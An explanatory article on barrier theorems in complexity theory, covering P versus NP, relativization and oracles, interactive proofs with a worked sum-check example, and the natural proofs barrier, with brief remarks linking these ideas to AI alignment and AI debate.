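# Barrier theorems as explanations of stalled progress, from P versus NP to AI alignment

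## The P versus NP problem and what a barrier theorem is

A barrier theorem is a proof that no technique in a precisely described family can settle a given problem. The best-known examples come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, and concern whether P equals NP. In *Complexity Barriers as Independence*, Kolokolova (2016) explains that such theorems come about when researchers fail to prove a statement, then fail to prove its negation, and then look for a reason why their attempts keep failing. AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend, also has long-standing open problems, and a few theorems there resemble barriers to varying degrees.

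### P and NP

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example. A Meta employee has the complete record of who is friends with whom on Facebook and must find 300 users who are all friends with each other, a group mathematicians call a clique. Checking a proposed list of 300 names is easy, since there are only 44,850 pairs to look up. Finding one is much harder. Even among 1,000 people there are more than 10^263 groups of 300, and according to Fortnow, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

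In complexity theory, an algorithm is "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most the length of the input raised to some fixed power. For an input of length n = 100, n^3 is a million, while the exponential function 2^n is about 10^30. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps also counts as fast, though it would take too long to run in practice. In his long survey *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) defends this convention on the grounds that a fast procedure that calls other fast procedures is still fast, and that the choice of computer doesn't affect which problems have fast algorithms.

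P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time; "no" answers need no certificate. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time program M and a polynomial p such that the answer on input x is "yes" exactly when M accepts (x, w) for some string w of length p(|x|). In the clique problem, x consists of the friendship network and a number k, and w is a list of k names. The number k has to be part of the input because, if it were fixed at 300, trying every group of 300 in a network of n people would take roughly n^300 steps, which is technically polynomial.

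Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking program can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It is enough to consider the clique problem, because it is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Thousands of other problems are also NP-complete. One is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations.

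### Circuits, diagonalization and oracles

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into one output bit. Its size is its number of gates. A clique circuit for n people has one input for each pair, set to 1 if the two are friends, and outputs 1 when a clique of the required size exists. Any polynomial-time program yields a family of polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length. A proof that clique circuits must grow faster than every polynomial would therefore show that P differs from NP.

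A circuit lower bound is a proof that a function needs circuits of at least a certain size. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved by counting that almost all functions of n bits need circuits of about 2^n/n gates or more. There are 2^(2^n) such functions, and far fewer circuits with substantially under 2^n/n gates. As Aaronson stresses, the proof does not identify a single hard function, so it does not show whether the clique problem needs large circuits.

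Diagonalization is a way to build a problem that every program on a list fails to answer correctly on at least one input. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used it in the 1960s to prove that programs can solve more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time. In outline, the input to the new problem is the text of a program M followed by n zeros. The correct answer is "no" if M, run on that input, stops within 2^n steps and outputs "yes". In every other case it is "yes". A program can work this out in exponential time by running M for up to 2^n steps. If a polynomial-time program also solved the problem, then on its own text followed by enough zeros it would stop within 2^n steps, and the correct answer would be the opposite of its output. This is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time program solves the problem.

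NP lies between P and exponential time, since a program with exponential time can try every certificate. Exponential time is strictly more powerful than P, so at least one of the steps, from P to NP or from NP to exponential time, must add power, but the argument doesn't show which. To separate P from NP in the same way, someone would have to construct a problem in NP that every polynomial-time program gets wrong on some input, and nobody has done that.

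An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers a fixed question in one step. P^A denotes the problems solvable in polynomial time by programs with access to oracle A, and NP^A the problems whose solutions such programs can check in polynomial time. With a clique oracle, every problem in NP becomes solvable in polynomial time. Theorists use oracles to change the rules of computation and see which proofs still work. The diagonal argument above still works when every program has the same oracle, because each step goes through as before. The relativization barrier starts from this observation.

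### Open since 1971

Stephen Cook posed the problem in its modern form in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently arrived at very similar notions. Kurt Gödel had raised much the same question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. The problem is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, the algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result does not imply that P differs from NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still listed P versus NP as open on December 3.

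Most experts expect that P and NP differ. Gasarch has polled researchers three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents held that view, and in 2012, 126 of 152 did. For the 2019 poll, Gasarch (2019) reports about 80% of 124 respondents, while *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports 88%. Both report 99% among experts, who were the respondents Gasarch judged to have thought hard about the problem.

For Aaronson, the strongest argument for the majority view, that P ≠ NP, is that no problem has been found to be both NP-complete and in P. Researchers have shown thousands of problems to be NP-complete and thousands of others to be in P. A single problem in both groups would prove P = NP, and none has turned up, even where the two groups come very close. A simple polynomial-time program can find an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses in any 3-SAT formula. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that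 P would equal NP if a polynomial-time program could guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even if only for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

Experts disagree much more about when a proof will come. Fortnow expects no proof within a lifetime, "by man or machine". Two days after the VP and VNP proofs, Aaronson (2026) wrote in a blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

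The P versus NP problem has stayed open for 55 years. A stall, meaning a long period of serious work without a solution, can have several causes.

One explanation is that the statement people are trying to prove is false. A contributor to *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) raises this possibility for P ≠ NP, and points out that many conjectures were settled only when someone worked in the right direction. Two cases from 2026 fit this description. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. That is still far from polynomial. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm also does not improve on existing methods for other NP problems such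 as the traveling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2^n steps. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of steps needed to multiply two tables of numbers grows with their size, is 9/4, although Aaronson had often heard colleagues say with extreme confidence that it was 2.

Another possibility is that the statement is true but its proof needs ideas that nobody has had. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) believes that P versus NP requires new techniques and that AI will not come up with them on its own.

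Many obscure problems remain open because too few people have tried to solve them. That is hardly the reason P versus NP remains open, since it has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000 and has attracted hundreds of flawed proofs.

Finally, a problem may remain open because nobody has yet put the right known ideas together. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that these were under 10% of the problems the company gave its AI, and that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to a solution. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, accepts the common description of AI as combining known ideas. If that is right, many of the 372 problems needed only the right combination. Gasarch also asks whether, if AI failed to solve a problem for ten years, we could safely assume that known techniques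 are not enough. Gasarch answers "Probably not", because AI will not have found every connection between the parts of mathematics by then, and the companies may have stopped looking.

A barrier theorem can show that some known techniques are inadequate, which failure alone cannot show, however long it lasts.

### The form of a barrier theorem

Barrier theorems share a common form, with three steps:

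1. Describe a technique family by a property that all the arguments in it have.
2. Exhibit a test world, a mathematical setting where every argument in the family still applies but the desired conclusion is false.
3. Conclude that no argument in the family can establish that conclusion.

As a non-technical example, suppose someone wants to prove that an unseen object is a ball, using only the shadow it casts on the floor under a lamp directly overhead. The technique family consists of all arguments that rely only on this shadow. The test world is a coin lying flat, which casts the same round shadow. Any conclusion that follows from the shadow must also hold for the coin, and the coin is not a ball, so no argument in the family can prove that the object is one. The object may still be a ball, and a second lamp at the side could settle the question.

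Complexity theorists can test a doubtful proof by checking whether the same argument would also prove something false. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP that relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3-SAT formulas. Aaronson recounts that skeptics considered XOR-SAT, a variant in which each clause is a linear equation over 0 and 1, so Gaussian elimination solves it in polynomial time. The solution sets of random XOR-SAT formulas have the same statistical properties. Deolalikar's argument would therefore also have shown that XOR-SAT is hard, so it had to contain a mistake, which readers located only later. A barrier theorem extends this check from one argument to every argument with a certain property, including those nobody has written yet.

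A test world where P equals NP blocks only proofs that they differ, so ruling out a proof of either answer takes two test worlds. The relativization barrier uses two oracles for this. The second step may also use, instead of a test world, a consequence that experts believe to be false. In the natural proofs barrier, a successful argument from the family would yield a way to break widely trusted cryptography. Such a barrier is conditional, and only as certain as the belief that the consequence is false.

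The third barrier around P versus NP, algebrization, extends relativization to certain algebraic methods. For each of the three barriers, theorists have found proofs of other results that get past it, though few get past all three. Kolokolova is optimistic about barriers in general, arguing that ruling out techniques with one property also gives researchers a direction to search for new ones.

### Stuck methods, impossibility and independence

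Authors often remark that their methods do not extend to a harder problem. Gasarch separates such remarks from formal results, where someone has defined a family of methods and proved a limit on what they can do. Fortnow's comment that "we really have no good approaches" to P versus NP is informal. It may well be right, but nobody can check it like a proof, and it does not identify a property that a better approach would have to avoid.

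An impossibility theorem is much stronger than a barrier. It proves that no technique can reach a goal under stated assumptions, while a barrier rules out only one family of techniques, so researchers can still look for one outside that family. The classic impossibility theorem is Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Anyone who wants such a program has to give up or change the assumptions. Barriers and impossibility theorems are easy to confuse in the case of P versus NP because P ≠ NP would itself be an impossibility theorem, about fast programs for problems like clique. The barriers limit the ways of proving P ≠ NP, but they are not evidence that it is false or that no proof exists.

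A statement is independent of a set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. One standard way to show this, explained in Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, is to start with a model of the axioms, a mathematical universe in which they all hold, and use it to construct one model where the statement is true and another where it is false. Gödel and Paul Cohen did this for the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all its subsets. These models serve as the test worlds, and the technique family is everything provable from the standard axioms of set theory, which covers practically all of ordinary mathematics.

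Nobody has shown that P versus NP is independent of the usual axioms, and Aaronson considers it unlikely. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi noticed that if a known method for proving arithmetical statements independent worked for P ≠ NP, then NP-complete problems would be solvable in n^(log log log log n) steps, which is almost polynomial, for infinitely many input lengths.

Barriers and independence are formally connected. Logicians can capture the reasoning in a technique family with a weak set of axioms, and the barrier then becomes a proof that P versus NP is independent of those axioms. Kolokolova treats all three barriers this way, though Aaronson cautions that for natural proofs the match between axioms and techniques is only approximate. In every case complexity theorists already have proofs that go beyond the weak axioms, so Aaronson takes the barriers to indicate "weaknesses in certain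 techniques, rather than in the foundations of mathematics".

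## Relativization and proofs that treat computation as a black box

A proof relativizes if it still works when every program in it has access to the same oracle. If such a proof shows that every problem in a class C is in a class D, it also shows that C^A is contained in D^A for every oracle A. If it shows that two classes differ, it also shows that they differ relative to every oracle.

Diagonalization relativizes because it uses only two facts about programs. A program's text can serve as input to another program, and one program can simulate another step by step with little slowdown. Both facts remain true when programs can query an oracle, because the simulator can make the same queries as the program it simulates and copy the answers. The earlier proof that exponential time is more powerful than polynomial time therefore also shows that P^A differs from EXP^A for every oracle A, where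 EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The proof treats programs as black boxes because it never depends on how they compute their output. Aaronson suggests that anyone who finds relativization banal should try to invent a technique that doesn't relativize, which he says is "harder than it sounds".

Complexity theory took many of its early methods from computability theory, which studies what programs can do with unlimited time. Almost every result in computability theory remains true when programs are given an oracle, so it was startling, as Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues recall in *Relativization*, that P versus NP behaves differently. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) constructed one oracle with which P and NP are equal and another with which they differ.

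### An oracle with which P equals NP

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time program can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. One example is to decide whether a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." is true, where the variables stand for true or false and a Boolean formula follows. Let A be an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem. Then

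NP^A ⊆ NPSPACE ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ P^A.

NPSPACE is the counterpart of PSPACE for programs that may guess as they go along. A program for a problem in NP^A guesses a certificate and asks A some questions of polynomial length. Polynomial memory is enough to compute A's answers without the oracle, so NP^A is contained in NPSPACE. Walter Savitch proved that a program can replace guessing with systematic search if it has the square of the original memory. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so NPSPACE is contained in PSPACE. Finally, a polynomial-time program can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating its input into a single question for A, so PSPACE is contained in P^A.

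So NP^A is contained in P^A. The reverse inclusion holds with any oracle, and the two classes are equal.

### An oracle with which P differs from NP

For any oracle B, let L(B) be the problem of deciding, given n zeros as input, whether B contains a string of length n. This problem is in NP^B because the string itself is the certificate, and one query to B confirms it. Baker and colleagues built a particular B in stages so that every polynomial-time program with access to B gets L(B) wrong on some input.

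They first listed all such programs as M1, M2, M3 and so on, where Mi takes fewer than p_i(n) steps on inputs of length n. B starts out empty. Stage i then goes as follows:

1. Choose a length n such that p_i(n) is below 2^n, and longer than any string that the earlier programs could have asked about.
2. Run Mi on n zeros, using B as it stands.
3. If Mi answers "yes", put no string of length n into B. If Mi answers "no", add one string of length n that Mi did not ask about.

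Mi is wrong in both cases. Step 3 needs a string that Mi has not queried, and counting shows that one exists. If Mi is limited to n^3 steps, for example, it can make at most 20^3 = 8,000 queries at n = 20. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of length 20, so more than a million remain unqueried.

Later stages must not change this result. In the original construction, the stage after n = 20 uses only strings longer than 1,048,576 bits. Mi cannot write a query that long in 8,000 steps, so it runs the same way and gives the same wrong answer with the finished B.

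A program for L(B) can get information about the strings in B only by querying the oracle one string at a time, while a program for the clique problem is given the whole friendship network and can search it for patterns. The oracle construction shows that brute-force search is unavoidable when candidates lack such structure, but it does not show how much the structure helps.

### What follows from the two oracles

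A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would also prove that P^A differs from NP^A, and a relativizing proof that P equals NP would also prove that P^B equals NP^B. Both consequences are false, so no relativizing proof can settle the question. This result does not depend on any unproven assumption.

Despite the two oracles, a proof can still use diagonalization and any number of other relativizing steps, as long as at least one step fails with some oracle. Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to separate P from NP, and that no general method of simulating guessing programs was likely to show them equal. They expected more from the study of specific, natural problems. Some people speculated early on that the axioms of set theory might not be enough to settle the question. Fortnow wrote in his 1994 survey, *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*,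 that most researchers had given up this view for lack of evidence.

The same method rules out relativizing proofs of much weaker statements. Aaronson describes an oracle, due to Christopher Wilson, with which every problem in NP has linear-size circuits and every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time. A proof that some problem in NEXP needs circuits of more than polynomial size would therefore have to use a non-relativizing step. Partly for this reason, many researchers in the 1980s turned to combinatorial arguments about the gates of circuits.

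### Interactive proofs

For about fifteen years, theorists treated a pair of conflicting oracles as near-conclusive evidence that a problem could not yet be solved. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, quote John Hopcroft, who observed in 1984 that nobody had yet solved a problem with such a pair, and that people generally took this to mean solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics". The first widely noticed counterexample came from interactive proofs.

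In an interactive proof, a randomized polynomial-time verifier checks a claim by exchanging messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, some prover must get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover may do so with probability above 1/3. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs.

Suppose the prover claims that two friendship networks differ, meaning that no renaming of the people turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, randomly renames the people and asks the prover which network it was. The prover can always tell if the claim is true but can only guess if it is false, and the chance of guessing right n times in a row is 2^(-n).

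Every problem in NP has an interactive proof, in which the prover sends the certificate. Researchers in the 1980s asked whether interactive proofs also exist for every problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates. One such problem is deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof, and conjectured that the same was true without an oracle.

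The idea resembles the construction of B. Let the claim be that the oracle contains no string of length 20, and let the verifier query the oracle at most 8,000 times. Suppose the claim is true and some prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. There are 1,048,576 strings of that length, so there must be at least one that the verifier queries with probability below 1%. Adding that string to the oracle makes the claim false, but if the prover repeats its strategy, the verifier's probability of accepting drops by less than one percentage point. It remains far above 1/3, so the verifier accepts a false claim too often.

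In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir soon extended the result to IP = PSPACE, and both papers appeared in a journal in 1992. Since the theorem is false relative to the Fortnow–Sipser oracle, no proof of it can relativize.

### Arithmetization and the step that fails

The new technique was arithmetization, which replaces a logical formula by a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs 0 and 1. "x AND y" becomes xy, "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and "x OR y" becomes x + y − xy. Take the formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x) AND (NOT y), which no assignment satisfies. Its polynomial is

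q(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

For each assignment of 0s and 1s, q is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The sum of q over all assignments is therefore the number of satisfying ones, and the prover's claim is that this sum is 0. With two variables the verifier could add up the four values alone, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 of them. The protocol, known as sum-check, avoids the addition:

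1. The prover adds up the values for y and leaves x open, which gives q1(x) = q(x, 0) + q(x, 1) = x(1 − x), and sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that q1(0) + q1(1) = 0.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 3, and computes q1(3) = −6. The prover sends q2(y) = q(3, y) = −2(3 − 2y)(1 − y). The verifier checks that q2(0) + q2(1) = −6.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5, computes q(3, 5) directly from the formula and compares it with q2(5). Both are −56, and the verifier accepts.

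The real protocol does all arithmetic modulo a prime p much larger than 2^n, where n is the number of variables. If the formula has satisfying assignments, the true sum is not 0, and the prover can pass the first check only by sending a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false polynomial almost certainly has the wrong value at a random point, and the prover has to support that value with another false polynomial. This continues until the last step, where the verifier uses the formula to check the value itself. Shamir extended the protocol to formulas with "for every" and "there is". Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

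With an oracle, the last step fails. Suppose the formula contains a gate A(x, y), which is true if the oracle contains the two-bit string xy. The verifier now needs the value of A at (3, 5), but the oracle answers questions only about strings of 0s and 1s. There is a polynomial that agrees with A on those strings and is linear in each variable:

A(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + A(0,1)(1 − x)y + A(1,0)x(1 − y) + A(1,1)xy.

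To compute the polynomial at (3, 5), the verifier has to ask the oracle about all four strings. For a gate with 20 inputs, the polynomial has 1,048,576 terms, and in general the verifier would have to ask about nearly all the strings. Ordinary formulas avoid this problem because the verifier can see their AND, OR and NOT gates and translate each one separately. The same obstacle matters for AI debate, where human judgement takes the place of the oracle.

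### The dispute over what oracles mean

After IP = PSPACE, Chang and colleagues concluded that conflicting oracles were no longer strong evidence that a problem is out of reach. Hartmanis and colleagues argued that they never should have been treated as such. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved that programs can solve more problems with f(n) units of memory than with f(n) steps, for a wide range of functions f. This theorem is false with a suitable oracle, although Hartmanis and colleagues describe its proof as essentially simulation and diagonalization. The simulating program uses less memory than the original, so it may not have room to write down the original's oracle queries.

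Fortnow's survey attributes most such examples to defects in how programs access the oracle. One example is the speedup theorem, by which a program can be made faster by any constant factor. The standard proof packs several symbols into one. The theorem fails with an oracle because the program still has to write its queries symbol by symbol, but it holds with every oracle if programs can submit packed queries. Fortnow found no such defect for interactive proofs.

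Hartmanis and colleagues also objected that "oracles do not relativize complexity classes, they only relativize the machines". IP and PSPACE contain the same problems, but a program with polynomial memory can ask exponentially many questions, while a verifier has time for only polynomially many. An oracle can therefore make the machines differ in power even though the classes are equal. The same objection applies to P and NP. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman showed that if a guessing program may ask only polynomially many questions across all its possible guesses, then an oracle that separates P from NP would prove P ≠ NP outright. This is a good reason not to read the oracle B as a sign that P and NP differ. The barrier still holds, because a proof that works with every oracle in the usual model would have to work with both A and B.

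Some theorists had hoped that random oracles would be more informative, because they have no structure designed to favor one class. A fair coin toss for each string decides whether the oracle contains it. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill proved that P and NP differ with probability 1 for such an oracle. They conjectured the random oracle hypothesis, that whatever holds with probability 1 for a random oracle also holds without one, which would have implied P ≠ NP.

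Stuart Kurtz found a counterexample to the random oracle hypothesis in 1983, but other researchers considered it too artificial to reject the hypothesis. Chang and colleagues supplied a natural one by proving that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 for a random oracle, even though they are equal without an oracle. The result also depends on exactly how IP is defined. If the verifier only has to be right with probability above 1/2, by however small a margin, the resulting class equals PSPACE with every oracle. Fortnow argued that nobody should have believed the hypothesis, because a random oracle contains a great deal of information, some of which a guessing program can find and an ordinary one cannot, whereas the real world corresponds to an empty oracle.

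Researchers also disagreed about why the interactive proof results do not relativize. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani attributed it to local checkability. In a written record of a computation, each step changes only a few symbols, so a checker can verify the record in small pieces. An oracle's answer depends on the whole question, which may be too long for such a checker to write down. Fortnow replied that this was only another defect in how the oracle is accessed. If the checker can point to the place in the record where the question appears, local checkability holds with every oracle. Fortnow thought the cause was algebraic, and as evidence he showed that IP = PSPACE also holds with oracles that include their own polynomial extensions, an idea also used in the algebrization barrier.

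Fortnow and Impagliazzo debated the matter at a conference in San Diego in 1993. Computational Complexity's *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993* (2009) recounts that they talked by the ocean for several hours beforehand and agreed on so much that the debate was not very heated.

Fortnow defended oracles on practical grounds. Researchers can use an oracle with which a statement fails to see which proofs not to attempt, and the lack of one can be a reason to keep trying. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman worked on a question about the class PP partly because nobody had found such an oracle, and they found a relativizing proof. In 2009 Fortnow added that since the debate, no technique had overturned any newly published oracle result. In Computational Complexity's *We Still Can't Beat Relativization* (2016), he judged that the field had found "no new non-relativizing techniques in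 the last 25 years", and that later non-relativizing theorems only applied the old ones.

Readers objected in the comments that Ryan Williams had proved a non-relativizing theorem in 2011. Williams showed that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC circuits, which have a constant number of layers and can count modulo a fixed number. His proof uses an algorithm that beats exhaustive search by examining the structure of these circuits. Dewan, in *On the hardness of proving circuit lower bounds*, lists it as avoiding all three barriers. The objection seems correct about techniques, but ACC circuits are very restricted and NEXP is far larger than NP, so the theorem brings us hardly closer to resolving P versus NP.

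### Quantum computers and an oracle from 2026

Theorists still construct oracles, including for statements whose truth they already know. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. It is contained in PSPACE and therefore in IP, so a prover can convince an ordinary computer of the result of any quantum computation. But the prover in that protocol needs far more power than a quantum computer has. In 2018, Urmila Mahadev found a protocol in which the prover needs only a quantum computer, but its security depends on a cryptographic assumption. Whether an efficient protocol exists without such an assumption has been an open question for decades.

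Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, proposed relativization as a proxy for prover efficiency, hoping that a protocol that worked with every oracle would be a step toward an efficient one. The sum-check protocol turns the quantum computation into one enormous sum, which discards its structure, and it is also the part that does not relativize. They found a relativizing protocol with several provers who cannot communicate, but the provers still seem to need more than quantum power. The single-prover case remained open.

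A few months later Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, constructed an oracle with which BQP is not contained in IP. The oracle encodes two functions f and g from n-bit strings to ±1, and the problem, called Forrelation, is to decide whether f is correlated with the Fourier transform of g. A quantum computer can tell correlated pairs from random ones with a constant advantage after a single query. Bouland and colleagues wrote an ordinary verifier's probability of acceptance as a tree of averages over its coin tosses and maxima over the prover's replies. They then replaced the maxima with smooth functions and showed that the result differs between correlated and random pairs by an amount that shrinks exponentially in n, so no prover can help the verifier tell them apart reliably. The idea behind an early version of the proof came from ChatGPT 6 Astra.

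Combined with the protocol for several provers, the oracle also separates IP from its multi-prover version. Fortnow had asked for such an oracle on page 40 of his 1989 thesis. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, November 2026) extended the separation to quantum algorithms that never make an error. There the correlation is exactly +1/2 or −1/2, and three questions are enough to tell which.

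BQP is known to lie inside IP, so the new oracle is not evidence against that containment. Bouland and colleagues offer the oracle as a partial explanation for the lack of progress on efficient verification. Any protocol with a single ordinary verifier and an efficient quantum prover must contain a non-relativizing ingredient. Mahadev's protocol has two, the cryptographic assumption and a reduction to a specific physical problem that does not carry over to computations with oracles. The explanation is only partial because sum-check is already non-relativizing but lacks an efficient prover. An efficient protocol without cryptography may still exist, but it would have to use the inner structure of the quantum computation.

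## Natural proofs and their conflict with cryptography

Relativization does not block arguments that examine the gates inside a circuit, and in the 1980s such arguments led to a series of lower bounds for restricted circuits. An AC0 circuit has a constant number of layers and polynomially many gates, and its AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. In the first half of the decade, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that no AC0 circuit computes parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates need more than polynomially many gates to solve the clique problem. Two years later Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved lower bounds for constant-depth circuits that can also count modulo a fixed prime, such as 3.

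The next step was to let the circuits count modulo 6, but progress stopped there. For more than twenty years nobody could show that even NEXP contains a problem that needs large circuits of this kind. In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich offered an explanation. They found that the known lower bounds, apart from those for circuits without NOT gates, all followed one pattern, which they called a natural proof. If strong cryptography exists, no natural proof can show that a problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

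### The three conditions

A function on n bits has a truth table, the list of its outputs on all N = 2^n inputs. There are 2^N such functions. For n = 10, a truth table has 1,024 bits and there are 2^1024 functions.

A natural proof identifies a property that hard functions can have and easy ones never do. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a draft of their textbook, treat the property as a map Φ that assigns 1 to functions with the property and 0 to the rest. They call it natural and useful against polynomial-size circuits if it meets three conditions:

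- **Constructive:** a program that receives the truth table of f can compute Φ(f) in N^O(1) steps, which is the same as 2^O(n).
- **Large:** Φ(f) = 1 for at least a fraction 1/N of all 2^N functions.
- **Useful:** if Φ(f) = 1, then f needs circuits of more than polynomial size, for example at least n^(log n) = (log N)^(log log N) gates.

For n = 10, the second condition requires at least 2^1014 functions to have the property. A natural proof that the clique problem is hard would show that the clique function has the property.

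### Parity as an example

The parity proof starts by fixing most of the input bits of an AC0 circuit. An AND gate with many inputs outputs 0 as soon as one of them is 0, so fixing bits simplifies many gates at once, and the circuit collapses layer by layer. For some ε > 0, one can always fix all but n^ε bits so that the circuit's output no longer depends on the remaining bits. But flipping any free bit changes the parity of the input, so no AC0 circuit can compute parity.

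A function has the corresponding property if it remains non-constant however all but n^ε of its input bits are fixed. The property is useful against AC0 because no function with an AC0 circuit has it.

It is constructive because a program can try every way of fixing bits and look up the remaining entries of the truth table. Fixing a bit to 0 or to 1 keeps one of its two values, and leaving it free keeps both, so each bit contributes a factor of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the number of look-ups. The total is at most 4^n = N^2, or about a million for n = 10.

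The property is also large. Let n = 10 and leave five bits free. There are 252 ways to choose the free bits and 32 ways to fix the others, which gives 8,064 cases. In each case 32 entries of the truth table remain, and in a random function they are all equal with probability 1/2^31. The probability that this happens in at least one case is less than 1 in 260,000, so nearly every function has the property.

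Some lower bound proofs only become natural after they are rewritten. To rewrite Smolensky's argument, Razborov and Rudich represented a function as a polynomial with arithmetic modulo 3. They multiplied it by all polynomials of degree below n/2, added further polynomials of low degree, and tested whether the resulting space has dimension at least 3N/4. Most random functions pass this test, which can be done with linear algebra.

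### Why a lower bound tends to cover random functions

Arora and Barak show why it is hard to write a proof about the clique problem that doesn't also apply to a large share of all functions. Their argument uses formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other gate. Suppose every function f has a score μ(f) such that a single input bit or its negation scores at most 1, and joining two functions by AND or OR gives a score no higher than the sum of their scores. By induction, μ(f) is then a lower bound on the size of any formula for f.

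Now suppose μ(f) = c for some hard function f. Pick a random function g, and let h be the function that is 1 wherever f and g differ. Then

f = (h AND NOT g) OR (NOT h AND g),

so c is at most μ(h) + μ(NOT g) + μ(NOT h) + μ(g), and at least one of these four scores is c/4 or more. Each of the four functions is uniformly random when considered alone. If fewer than a quarter of all functions scored at least c/4, some choice of g would put all four scores below c/4, which is impossible. So at least a quarter of all functions score c/4 or more. Anyone who finds such a measure for the clique function has also proved something about random functions.

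Razborov's theorem on circuits without NOT gates is an exception. Such circuits compute only monotone functions, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. A random function is almost never monotone, and, according to Arora and Barak, nobody has found a good definition of a random monotone function.

### From a natural property to broken cryptography

A pseudorandom function is an easily computed function, chosen by a secret key, that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build one from a generator that stretches m random bits into 2m bits that look random. To compute the function on an input x, one applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. One then does the same to the kept half for each remaining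 bit of x, and outputs the first bit of the final string. When x has 10 bits, ten rounds compute any of the 1,024 entries in the function's truth table.

With a 100-bit key, this procedure yields at most 2^100 of the 2^1024 functions on 10 bits, so a random function is one of them with probability at most 2^(−924). Anyone with unlimited time could recognize the pseudorandom functions by trying all 2^100 (about 10^30) keys, so they are secure only against attackers with limited time.

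Razborov and Rudich's argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose some natural property Φ is useful against all polynomial-size circuits.
2. Fix a key and build it into a circuit for the pseudorandom function. The circuit has polynomial size, so by usefulness Φ is 0 for every key.
3. By largeness, Φ is 1 for a random function with probability at least 1/N.
4. By constructivity, a program can compute Φ in N^O(1) steps. This program accepts random functions with probability at least 1/N and never accepts pseudorandom ones, so it tells them apart.

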